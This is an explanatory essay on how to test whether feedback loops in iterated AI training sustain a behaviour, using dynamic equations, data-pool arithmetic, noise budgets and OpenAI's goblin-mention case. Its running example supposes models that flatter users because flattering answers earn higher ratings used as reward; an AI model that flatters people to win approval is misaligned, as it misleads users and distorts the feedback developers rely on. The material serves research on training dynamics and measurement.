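# Lags, run length and statistical power in experiments on slow feedback loops in iterated training

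## What does it mean to say that a training loop maintains a behaviour?

Iterated training means training successive versions of an AI system, each partly on what earlier versions produced. For example, some of a language model's answers end up on web pages, in its developers' store of examples, or in front of users who rate them. The developers then train the next model on those pages, examples or ratings. Something similar happens in populations of artificial agents that play games or exchange messages, when the next generation copies the behaviour of the more successful agents. In all these cases, what a system does affects what its successor learns. This causal path is usually called a feedback loop.

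A feedback loop may keep a behaviour going. Suppose that a model flatters its users, that users rate flattering answers highly, and that the developers turn the ratings into reward, the numerical signal that training pushes a model to increase. The next model will probably flatter as well, and its users will again rate it highly. This suggests that the loop maintains the flattery. If it does, the developers can reduce flattery by changing what they do with the ratings; otherwise, rebuilding their data pipeline would not reduce it. A *maintenance claim* is the claim that a behaviour persists because its effects feed back and sustain it, so that it would fade or drift if someone cut the feedback.

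The obvious test is to cut the loop and see what happens to the behaviour. Cutting the loop means removing the path from the behaviour's effects to later training while leaving everything else unchanged. In the flattery case, researchers might train on the same number of ratings but take them all from a fixed archive that the current models did not contribute to.

Describing such a test requires four terms. A *round* is one cycle of training, deployment or sampling, and collection of the data for the next training. A *chain* is one complete sequence of successive models or populations, each of which learns from material left by the one before it. Two chains that start from the same place and get the same treatment will still diverge, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the sampling of outputs. A *seed* is the number that fixes those choices in a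 run, and chains with different seeds serve as repetitions of the same experiment. *Statistical power* is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. An experiment with 30% power to detect a ten-point drop will miss a real ten-point drop 70% of the time, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the loop does nothing.

### Explaining a practice by its effects

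Social scientists argued over claims of this kind long before anyone trained a language model. They call them functional explanations, claims that a practice exists or persists because of what it does. In *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* (2006), Harold Kincaid, a philosopher of social science, gives two classic examples: Durkheim explained the division of labour by the solidarity it creates, and Marx explained the state by what it does for the ruling class.

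Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, read Durkheim differently. On their reading, he claimed that the division of labour produces solidarity but was careful not to claim that it exists for that reason. Whoever is right about Durkheim, the two claims are easy to confuse, and showing what a practice does does not show why it persists. For example, a model's flattery could earn high ratings but persist for some other reason. To claim that training maintains the flattery is to claim that it earns high ratings and persists because of them.

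A behaviour's effects can help explain why it recurs, because the effects of earlier instances can be among the causes of later ones. Elster illustrates this with a crying child in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007). The child first cries because it is in pain, but if crying brings attention from its parents, it may start to cry more than it otherwise would have. Elster adds that something other than the loop must account for the first occurrence, and the same is true in training. A loop through user ratings could explain why the tenth model flatters, but the first model's flattery must have another cause.

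The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe drew the loop as a diagram in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968). A structure, meaning some practice or arrangement, acts on a variable and holds it near a certain level, while outside pressures, which he called tensions, push it away. An arrow back from the variable to the structure shows that a disturbance increases the activity that counters it. In a central heating system, the furnace is the structure, room temperature is the variable, and cold weather is the tension. Stinchcombe defined a functional explanation as one in which the consequences of a behaviour are "essential elements of the causes of that behavior". Williams (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, a set of graduate seminar notes with the instructor's comments, quotes him as saying that such explanations are "merely a special case of causal theory", with results that researchers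 can check against the facts.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen needed functional explanation to defend Marx's theory of history, in which an economic structure lasts because it promotes the development of a society's productive forces. He defended this kind of explanation by distinguishing knowing why something happened from knowing how. In a passage that Williams quotes, Cohen gives the example of the giraffe. Someone can correctly say that a species developed long necks because they were useful for its diet, without saying how that usefulness led to the necks. The explanation can be true even if the mechanism is unknown. As evidence for such an explanation, Cohen proposed comparing parallel cases, including some that agree with it and some that do not.

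Another student in the same seminar, Elizabeth Holzer, worried that a survey of parallel cases would turn up spurious correlations. She cited a cereal advertisement which said that children who ate breakfast did better at school, when social class accounted for both. The instructor replied that the breakfast finding is not a functional explanation, because it concerns only the effect of eating breakfast. A functional explanation would have to show that doing well at school in turn makes children eat breakfast. The instructor called this return path "the crux", and it is the part that people most often leave out.

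Elster's complaint is that they leave it out nearly always. In a formulation of 1983, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reproduce, he set five conditions for explaining a pattern X by its function F for a group Z:

1. F is an effect of X.
2. F is good for Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The people in Z do not recognise F, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

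Authors tend to assume the fifth condition without demonstrating it. Elster's example is revenge, which anthropologists have credited with useful effects such as controlling population and enforcing norms where there is no central authority. Even if revenge has these effects, they might be accidental. To show that they sustain the practice, one must demonstrate the feedback mechanism, which Elster calls "indispensable". Until somebody does so, he recommends treating the explanation as if it were invalid.

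Most of the five conditions can be dropped for a training loop. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa argue that requiring effects to be unintended and unrecognised was a mistake even for societies, because hardly anything meets that requirement and hidden benefits are easy to invent. Flattery also doesn't have to benefit anyone to reproduce itself. The remaining conditions are that the behaviour has an effect and that the effect maintains the behaviour. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa distinguish two ways this can happen, and both can occur in training. In selection, some variants are copied more than others, as when developers keep only the highest-rated answers for the next training set. In reinforcement, an existing pattern grows stronger or weaker depending on its consequences, as when ratings serve as reward.

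Kincaid accepts that there must be a return path but denies that researchers must describe it before believing it exists. In *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences* (1990), he conceded that much functionalism is bad science but blamed the way it is practised, not the principle. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, he split a functional explanation into two claims, that A has the effect B and that A persists because of that effect. The summary says he proposed testing them like other causal claims, by controlling for anything else that might link the effect to the persistence. In a hostile review of Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), Kincaid called accounts of practices that persist through feedback "common and powerful social explanations" and pointed out that people often explain things without supplying a mechanism.

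In the later *Mechanisms, good and bad*, Kincaid (2021) observes that a mechanism between A and B is itself a cause of B. If every causal claim needs a mechanism, then the claims that A causes the mechanism and that the mechanism causes B each need one too, and so on without end. We can know that a ball broke a window without knowing the steps in between. Kincaid concludes that evidence about mechanisms can be essential, useful or even harmful, depending on the case.

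This reply leaves one complication unresolved. Daniel Steel argued in *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* (2005) that functional explanations do pose a special problem for testing, because they involve second-order causal claims. In an ordinary causal claim, the cause is an event or a condition. In a functional explanation, such as "flattery persists because it raises ratings", the cause is itself a causal relation. Removing the flattery for a while and measuring the ratings tests whether flattery raises ratings, but not whether this effect makes the flattery persist. Steel proposed solving this problem by finding the mechanism.

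Experiments on training loops have another remedy, since researchers who run the pipeline can cut the loop, which switches off the relation itself and leaves the behaviour alone. This also makes the dispute between Elster and Kincaid matter much less. In a laboratory the path is known, because someone wrote the code that carries ratings from one round to the next. But nobody knows in advance whether the path carries enough influence to make a difference, and nobody can find out from even a detailed description of the pipeline. On this point I think Kincaid has the stronger argument.

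an intervention on the path is evidence about the path, whether or not anyone can narrate each step. Elster's demand keeps its force outside the laboratory, for instance where a model's text reaches its successor through the open web and nobody can trace how much of it arrives.

### The loop, inertia and outside causes

A behaviour may persist from round to round for any of three reasons: the loop sustains it, it is fading by itself too slowly for anyone to notice (inertia), or some outside cause renews it each round.

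Inertia also appears in the social science literature, where Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa use the human appendix as an analogy for practices that have outlasted the process that selected them. In training, inertia arises when developers start each new model from the old one's weights or reuse most of the old data. An outside cause might be a fixed collection of human writing, full of flattery, that developers include in every round regardless of what the models do.

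One equation holds all three:

x(t+1) = c + rho·x(t) + g·x(t−d) + noise

The strength of the behaviour in round t is x(t), on a scale from 0 to 100. The constant c is what outside causes add each round. The carry-over, rho, is the fraction of a deviation that survives one round when the loop is cut, so rho·x(t) is the contribution of inertia. The loop gain, g, is how much one unit of the behaviour adds, through the loop, to the behaviour in a later round. The delay, d, accounts for the several rounds that the effects of a behaviour may need to reach training. The noise has an average of zero and represents random differences between runs.

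Take c = 2, rho = 0.9 and g = 0.05. To find where the behaviour settles, ignore the noise and look for a level x* that reproduces itself. At that level x(t+1), x(t) and x(t−d) are all equal to x*, so

x* = c + rho·x* + g·x*, which gives x* = c / (1 − rho − g).

With the loop intact, the resting level is 2 / (1 − 0.9 − 0.05) = 2 / 0.05 = 40. Cutting the loop sets g to zero, and the level becomes 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 / 0.1 = 20. Neither result depends on the delay, which only affects how long the behaviour takes to reach its resting level. The formula holds only when rho + g is below 1. At or above 1, the behaviour has no resting level and climbs until it reaches the top of the scale, where a linear equation no longer describes it.

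A loop's contribution in a single round is a poor guide to how much it matters. At the resting level of 40, each round's score consists of 2 points from outside causes, 36 from carry-over and 2 from the loop. Removing the loop's 2 points halves the behaviour in the long run, because nine tenths of what the loop adds in one round is still there in the next, and 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on adds up to 20. The resting level is also very sensitive to the gain, and would be about 33 with g = 0.04 and 50 with g = 0.06. A maintenance claim is therefore best stated as a quantity. In this example the loop accounts for 20 of the 40 points, and the flattery would survive without it at half strength.

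We can compare this behaviour with two others that are also at 40 but do not depend on a loop. One has only inertia (c = 0, rho = 0.99) and is decaying to zero. The other has a stronger outside cause (c = 4, rho = 0.9) and settles at 4 / 0.1 = 40. The table leaves out the noise and counts rounds from when the cut takes effect.

| Why the behaviour persists | Left alone, after 3 rounds | Loop cut, after 3 rounds | Loop cut, after 20 rounds |
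|---|---|---|---|
| Loop (c = 2, rho = 0.9, g = 0.05) | 40.0 | 34.6 | 22.4 |
| Inertia (c = 0, rho = 0.99, g = 0) | 38.8 | 38.8 | 32.7 |
| Outside cause (c = 4, rho = 0.9, g = 0) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

After three rounds without intervention, the three behaviours are within 1.2 points of one another. If chains with the same treatment commonly differ by five points, nobody could tell the behaviours apart just by watching. Cutting the loop makes them easier to distinguish, but the gap between the behaviour maintained by the loop and the one that persists through inertia is only about four points after three rounds, compared with ten after twenty.

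In the row for inertia, the score falls from 40 to 32.7 whether or not the loop is cut. Researchers who cut the loop and see this fall might well conclude, wrongly, that the loop had been sustaining the behaviour. They can detect the mistake only by comparing the result with chains whose loop is still intact.

A loop can also matter as much as the one in the example but take far longer to detect. Suppose c = 0.2, rho = 0.99 and g = 0.005. The behaviour again settles at 40 with the loop and at 20 without it, but three rounds after the cut it is still at 39.4, which is closer to the 40 expected from an outside cause than the value expected from pure inertia is. So even an intervention may not rule out any of the three explanations within a few rounds. Someone defending a maintenance claim therefore always has an excuse to ask for more rounds. Elster (1984), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, had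 already complained about functional arguments that survive by "juggling with the time scale".

In training, a behaviour's return to a common level from different starting points is poor evidence of a loop. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, reports that Stinchcombe tied functional explanation to this tendency, and that it can be taken as evidence of a circular causal chain. But the behaviour with only an outside cause has no loop, and it still converges on 40. After twenty rounds it reaches about 36 in a chain that starts at 10, and about 44 in a chain that starts at 70.

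### Loops that correct

The flattery loop is *self-reinforcing* because more of the behaviour now leads to more of it later. Removing the loop lowers the level. Stinchcombe's furnace, by contrast, has a *corrective* loop, in which a departure from the set level causes a change in the opposite direction. According to Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, such a loop needs a built-in goal, a monitor that compares the present state with the goal, and an effector that acts on the difference. Developers have built all three if they measure how often a model refuses requests and add or withdraw training examples to bring the rate back to a target.

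Suppose that the target is 40 and that each round of training corrects a tenth of the gap. Leaving out the delay for simplicity, the behaviour follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·(40 − x(t)) + noise,

which is the earlier equation with c = 4, rho = 1 and g = −0.1. The constant 4 belongs to the correction here, so cutting the loop removes it along with the gain. What remains is x(t+1) = x(t) + noise. Nothing now pulls the score towards 40, and nothing pushes it away either. Each chain wanders.

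The average over many chains therefore stays at 40 after the cut, but the chains spread out more widely around it. Researchers who look only for a lower average will miss this and may conclude that the loop had no effect. If the noise in each round has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the chains around the target levels off at about 4.6 points with the loop intact. Without the loop, it is 2 times the square root of the number of rounds, or 10 points after 25 rounds. The difference is as hard to see early on as in the self-reinforcing case. Four rounds after a common start, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points with the loop and 4.0 without it.

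The contrast is plainer under a steady outside pressure, which Stinchcombe calls tension. If something pushes the refusal rate up by half a point per round, the rate rises to 45 with the loop intact and stays there, because the correction then cancels the push. With the loop cut, it keeps rising at the same pace, passing 45 after ten rounds and reaching 60 after forty.

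## Why do the effects of an intervention take several rounds to appear?

After researchers cut the loop in the flattery example, the score takes about twenty rounds to fall most of the way from 40 to 20. Such a delay can come from material already on its way into the next training, from weights or old data that developers carry over, or from people's slowness to change their habits. Except for people's habits, these causes follow from the training recipe, so anyone who knows it can work out roughly how long to wait.

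### Material already in the pipeline

Developers usually collect conversations, send them out for rating, filter the results and then train for weeks or months. If they stop collecting ratings today, the next model may still learn from ratings that users gave last month. This lag is the delay d in the equation. The d rounds after an intervention are *dead time*, in which the intervention cannot have any effect.

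Suppose d = 3 in the flattery example and researchers stop collecting user ratings in round 0. The ratings from before the cut keep adding their 2 points per round for three more rounds, so the score stays at exactly 40. It then drops to 38 in round 4, 36.2 in round 5 and 34.6 in round 6. Researchers who stop the experiment after round 3 will find no effect, even if they run a thousand chains instead of five, because more chains average out noise but don't make the effect appear sooner.

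Experimenters can avoid most of the dead time by cutting the loop where data enters training and discarding the data waiting there. They then need to replace it with other data, such as the fixed archive of ratings mentioned earlier. A company has less freedom to do this. If it starts a new model every two months and takes six months to get from collecting data to releasing a model, about three models are in progress at any moment, and a fix will miss all of them unless someone interrupts the work.

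### Weights carried from one version to the next

Some developers start every round from the same base model, while others continue from the previous version's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This choice largely determines how fast a behaviour can fade.

Suppose that one round of training moves a model a fraction a of the way from its present behaviour to the level that its training data would produce on their own:

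x(t+1) = (1 − a)·x(t) + a·(data level)

In the running example, the data level is 20 + 0.5·x(t) if we leave out the dead time. The 20 comes from outside the loop, for instance from human writing, and the 0.5·x(t) comes from ratings of the current model. With a = 0.1, this gives x(t+1) = 2 + 0.9·x(t) + 0.05·x(t), where the carry-over rho is 1 − a = 0.9. If developers restart from the base model, none of the old score carries over in the weights, so a is 1 and the equation becomes x(t+1) = 20 + 0.5·x(t).

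Both recipes use the same data and the same loop, and both settle at 40 with the loop intact and at 20 without it. But the restarted model drops from 40 to 20 in one round, while the continued model drops only 2 points in that round. When weights carry over, each round removes the same fraction of the remaining deviation, so it decays exponentially. The time constant, tau = 1/ln(1/rho), is the number of rounds a deviation takes to fall to about 37% of its initial size. The half-life is 0.69 tau.

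| Carry-over (rho) | Fall after 1 round | Fall after 3 rounds | Half-life in rounds | Rounds to complete 90% of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (restart) | 20.0 | 20.0 | none | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 69 | 230 |

The loop accounts for exactly 20 points in every row. A three-round experiment would detect all 20 in the top row but almost none in the bottom row, so readers of an experiment on preference training need to know which recipe the researchers used.

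Rho also depends on the behaviour and the training recipe. A round of training on mathematics problems might barely change a model's flattery but eliminate its habit of answering in bullet points. Researchers can't infer rho from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They have to estimate it for the behaviour they care about by raising or lowering that behaviour in a chain without the feedback loop and measuring how quickly it returns to its previous level.

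### Old data in a growing pool

Even when developers restart from a base model, an intervention may take effect slowly if they keep their old data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a company that trains an image tagger on photographs and tags from the internet. Some people go on tagging their pictures by hand, while others accept the model's tags. Later the company collects everything again and trains a new model on it. If the first model tends to label female doctors as nurses, the new model's training data will include those mistakes.

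Each round adds m samples with human labels and k samples with labels from the latest model, and nothing ever leaves the pool. After t rounds the pool holds n(t) = n(0) + t·(m + k) samples, and its composition is

P(t) = [n(t−1)/n(t)]·P(t−1) + [m/n(t)]·P(0) + [k/n(t)]·M(t−1)

P(t) is the distribution of the training data in round t, and P(0) is the original human distribution. M(t−1) is the distribution produced when the previous round's model labels new inputs. The equation adds the old pool, the new human data and the new model-labeled data, each weighted by its share of the total.

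The weight on the old pool, n(t−1)/n(t), works like a carry-over that grows each round. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the pool began with 50,000 images and gained 5,000 a round. Old data made up 91% of the pool in the first round and 99% in the ninetieth, so a cut takes effect more slowly the longer such a loop has been running.

Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on how far a bias can grow in such a pool. Suppose that a newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its data by at most δ, and that this error does not get worse as the dataset grows. In the long run the original stock becomes a negligible part of the pool, and models supply a share s = k/(m+k) of the data. If the models have an excess bias of b, the pool has an excess of s·b, and the next model adds at most δ to that. So b cannot exceed s·b + δ, and therefore cannot exceed δ/(1 − s), which Taori and Hashimoto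 write as δ·(m+k)/m. This limit is 2δ when models label half of the new data and 5δ when they label 80% of it.

They then ran the process with real models, using three seeds for each setting. Every round, they trained the image models from scratch and reset GPT-2 small, a language model, to its pretrained weights, so only data could carry a bias forward. In a set of pictures where half showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8% over 90 rounds when models labelled 80% of the new data, and by 0.3% when they labelled half. The bias was much worse in a task that used pictures of activities, where about 70% of the human labels were female. The first model already chose "female" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds its successors did so 97% or 95% of the time, depending on the share of new data that models labelled. Because the initial error was 20 points, the theoretical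 limit was above 100% and didn't constrain the result.

How quickly a model's output changes depends on more than the size of the pool. When GPT-2 produced text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, exceeding the theoretical limit. When it drew words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the pool grew at the same rate.

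These experiments follow a bias as it builds up, but the equation also describes how one fades. If a pool holds ten batches, all affected by the loop, and developers add one clean batch per round after the cut, the affected share after n rounds is 10/(10 + n). That share falls to 50% after 10 rounds but takes 90 rounds to reach 10%. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with dog pictures, the initial 50,000 images likewise make up a tenth of the pool once it reaches 500,000, although there the initial images were the clean part.

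To convert shares into scores, we assume that a model restarted from the base each round would score 20 if trained only on clean data and 40 if trained only on affected data, and that its score rises linearly with the share of affected data. The last column repeats the running example, with rho = 0.9 and no old data.

| Rounds after the cut | Affected share of the pool | Score, old data kept | Score, weights kept |
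|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 77% | 35.4 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| 20 | 33% | 26.7 | 22.4 |
| 30 | 25% | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| 90 | 10% | 22.0 | 20.0 |

In a pool, each halving of the affected share takes twice as long as the one before, because each new batch is a smaller part of a larger whole. The first halving takes 10 rounds, the next 20 and the one after that 40. An exponential decay that also halved in the first 10 rounds would keep halving every 10 and reach 10% after about 33. Researchers who fitted an exponential curve to early data would therefore expect the behaviour to be nearly gone when almost a quarter of the pool was still affected. They would have little early warning, because the two scores in the table are less than a point apart after three rounds.

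Developers who continue from old weights and also keep old data get both delays, because the model's score moves slowly toward the level in the data, which is itself falling slowly. With the numbers above, the score would still be 39.1 after three rounds and 35.2 after ten.

Some training recipes shorten the wait. If developers train only on the ten most recent batches, the affected share falls by ten percentage points a round and reaches zero after ten rounds. If they can identify the affected material, they can delete it instead of waiting for new data to dilute it. Identifying it is easy in a laboratory, where every file has a known origin, and much harder with text from the open web.

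### People who adapt slowly

In Taori and Hashimoto's model, people take the same kinds of pictures and apply the same tags whatever the tagger does. Taori and Hashimoto describe this as a restriction and point to a wider literature on *performative prediction*, in which the data can change in any way in response to the deployed model. They add that most experiments in that literature have used very simple models because interactions with people are so hard to reproduce.

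There is some evidence that such interactions are happening with language models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, review corpus studies of words that chatbots overuse. Kobak and colleagues studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimate that language models were involved in at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Kousha and Thelwall find that words associated with models have become more frequent across six scholarly databases. These studies cannot show whether researchers are pasting in generated text, having a model edit their drafts, or picking up the style themselves.

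A cut may take longer to work if people have picked up the model's style than if they only publish text it generated. Generated text stops appearing when people stop generating it or when the model changes. But someone who has learned to write like a chatbot may go on doing so for years, and filtering out the model's own text would leave their writing in, because it counts as human data.

Ratings could lag in the same way. Wu and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues found, in experiments with 2,405 participants, that people preferred and trusted assistants that validated them. If users accustomed to praise give a plainer model lower scores, their ratings will keep favouring flattery for some time after the developers change course. This is speculation, and no one knows how quickly such a habit would fade.

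Experimenters usually remove this delay by replacing users with a fixed program that rates answers. This produces results sooner, but it also removes the part of the loop in which people's tastes change. If those changes sustain the flattery in real life, an experiment with a fixed rater won't show that they do.

### Corrections that arrive late

In a self-reinforcing loop, a delay only postpones the change. In a corrective loop, a delay can also cause overshoot, because a correction based on old measurements continues after the problem has gone.

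Take the refusal rate with a target of 40. Suppose it has drifted up to 60, where it has stood for a few rounds when the developers start correcting it. Each round they remove 40% of the gap, but their measurements are two rounds old:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.4·(40 − x(t−2))

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 34.7 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 44.5 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

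In round 2 the rate is 44, nearly on target, but the developers are still using the measurement of 60 from round 0, so they take off another 8 points and overshoot. The rate falls to 29.6, then climbs past the target again and peaks at 45.0. With up-to-date measurements, the same correction would have lowered the rate smoothly, to 52, 47.2, 44.3 and so on.

In a short run, an observer may see only half of this swing and could easily mistake it for a trend. Rounds 0 to 5 show a steady fall that ends ten points below the target, and rounds 5 to 11 show a steady rise.

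Cutting the loop can also mislead researchers, because the apparent effect depends on when they cut it. If they switch off all correction at round 5, the refusal rate stays near 29.6, while an untouched chain rises to 45.0 over the next six rounds, so the loop seems to push refusals up. If they switch it off at round 11, the rate stays near 45.0, while the untouched chain falls to about 37.6 over the next six rounds, so the loop seems to push refusals down. Both impressions are correct for those six rounds, but the loop as a whole keeps the rate near 40.

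For a given delay, the strength of the correction determines whether the rate swings. With measurements two rounds old, a correction of up to about 15% of the gap, such as the 10% correction considered earlier, brings the rate back without overshooting. A stronger correction overshoots, and above about 62% each swing is larger than the last.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and how the company tried to stop them. This is the best-documented commercial case of a habit that outlasted attempts to remove it.

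OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming at the time, but there was a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the mentions were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT. It instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as the average response without it.

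The company then looked at reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model produces answers and receives reward for them. It compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

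OpenAI attributes the model's habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the habit, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples, and this reinforces the habit further. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

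In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell, which OpenAI attributes to the retirement. The drop doesn't measure how quickly a trained habit fades, because if two thirds of the mentions came from one personality, withdrawing it would remove up to two thirds of them at once without changing the model's weights.

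OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even compared with GPT-5.4's responses outside that personality. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, which makes this a case of dead time. Anyone who judged the repair by GPT-5.5 would have wrongly concluded that it had failed or even made things worse, because it had not yet had a chance to work. Meanwhile, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". An instruction like this hides a habit without removing it from the weights, so any later fading is harder to see.

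The goblins are weak evidence for a loop. OpenAI had no comparison line of models in which the loop stayed intact. It applied several remedies together, so even if the goblins disappeared completely, that would not show which remedy had worked. Nobody separately tested the reuse of outputs, which is the step that closes the loop. Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data shows that a path existed but not how much it contributed.

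A simpler explanation is that developers may have applied the same reward favoring mentions of creatures to every new model. Each model would then learn the habit afresh, even if it never saw its predecessor's answers. In the equation, the reward would be part of the outside cause c, and the loop gain g could be zero. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have had to train one version with the reward but without the reused answers, and another with the reused answers but without the reward. This would have been expensive for a company trying to ship a product, so it is understandable that OpenAI skipped it.

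One link in the chain does have experimental support, namely that a habit can spread beyond the setting in which it was trained, as OpenAI believes happened with Nerdy. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, and then tested them under others. How far the habit spread varied widely with the training prompt. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread broadly, while one learned under some more unusual prompts did not spread.

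Their work also suggests that when weights carry over between rounds, a model's history can change how strongly it responds to new training. They measured how narrow a habit was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. After training on goblins under a single unusual prompt, the gap averaged 63.5 points. When they first trained the model on goblins without any system prompt, the gap was only 4.8 points. Part of this difference is ordinary carry-over, since the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins. But earlier training also made later habits spread more widely when the two stages taught different behaviours, which carry-over of the first habit cannot explain. If a model's history does have this effect, the gain g would change from round to round, and an estimate from early in a chain might be wrong later on.

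There seems to be no public answer to whether the goblins have faded. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on verbal tics up to 1 October 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any company. In September, OpenAI published goals and selected examples for the writing of its GPT-6 models, but no rates. Outsiders would struggle to measure the rates themselves. The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes spending about an hour with OpenAI's models and failing to get a goblin with simple one-message prompts, even though LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had evidence of the habit in its own traffic. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the goblin rate of each model since GPT-5.5, measured on the same prompts and without the instruction that suppresses goblins.

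## Where does the noise between runs come from, and what counts as one observation?

Chains diverge even when they are treated identically, so researchers who compare a few chains with the loop cut to a few with it intact have to judge whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce. They compare that difference with the between-run noise, sigma, which is the standard deviation of the outcome across chains that received the same treatment.

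### Three sources of variation

Chance enters at three points. The chains may start from different models. In every round, random choices decide the order of the training examples, the answers the model samples, and which of those answers users rate. Finally, researchers measure the behaviour with a limited number of test prompts and answers, and they often ask another language model to act as judge and score the answers. If these sources are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

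sigma² = V(start) + V(rounds) + V(evaluation)

The second part grows along the chain. In the flattery example with the loop cut, 90% of a random push in one round is still there in the next round, and 81% in the round after that. A chain's score therefore contains every push it has received, with the older ones discounted:

deviation after t rounds = rho^t·(starting deviation) + e(t) + rho·e(t−1) + rho²·e(t−2) + …

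Here e(t) is the push in round t. If the pushes have a standard deviation of s, then

V(rounds) = s²·(1 − rho^(2t)) / (1 − rho²)

With s = 2 points and rho = 0.9, the standard deviation across chains is 2.0 points after one round, 3.1 after three and 4.3 after ten, and it levels off at 4.6. An intact loop feeds back random pushes as well as flattery. If we ignore the delay, this raises the effective carry-over to rho + g = 0.95, and the standard deviation levels off at 6.4 points.

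A difference between starting models shrinks to 12% of its original size after 20 rounds, but only if developers train each round from the previous round's weights. If they return to the base model every round, they reintroduce its peculiarities, so these never fade.

Experimenters can remove V(start) from their data by starting all chains from one model, but their conclusions then apply only to that model. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit in one of its own seed tests, where the runs shared an initial model and so their spread doesn't measure the variation of the full pipeline. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), a study of genetic sequence models, separates the variation due to pretraining from that due to finetuning. Its researchers finetuned one pretrained model with three seeds, then pretrained three models and finetuned each once. The spread in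 the second set includes both sources, so subtracting the first variance from the second gives an estimate of what pretraining contributes, though a very rough one with three runs each.

### More test prompts help only a little

Suppose that for each chain researchers use p prompts, sample m answers to each, and draw K judges at random from a large pool. The variance is then

sigma² = V(start) + V(rounds) + v(prompt)/p + v(answer)/(p·m) + v(judge)/K

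The last three terms simplify a result from *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026). Only two of the five terms are divided by the number of prompts, so adding prompts does not change the other three.

For example, let the flattery score be the percentage of test answers that flatter. With 400 prompts and one answer each, a chain that has settled at a score of 20 has a sampling error of √(20·80/400) = 2.0 points. Combined with the 4.6 points of noise from the rounds, and ignoring noise from the judge, this gives a sigma of 5.0. With 40,000 prompts, the sampling error falls to 0.2 points, but sigma only falls to 4.6. Quadrupling the number of chains would halve the standard error of the group's average. Sigma can be rounded to 5 points in this example, although chains with the loop intact would scatter somewhat more.

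The choice of judge can add far more variance to a score than the choice of prompts. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, and then judge all the answers. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave itself an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 5.99. For Qwen's score, the variance between judges was 0.947. The other components added up to 3.28 for a single question, or 0.04 for an average over 80. With only one judge, the choice of judge therefore accounts for about 96% of the variance in the average, and adding 8,000 questions would not reduce the 0.947. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges across the questions, which cancels the average differences between judges without adding any model calls.

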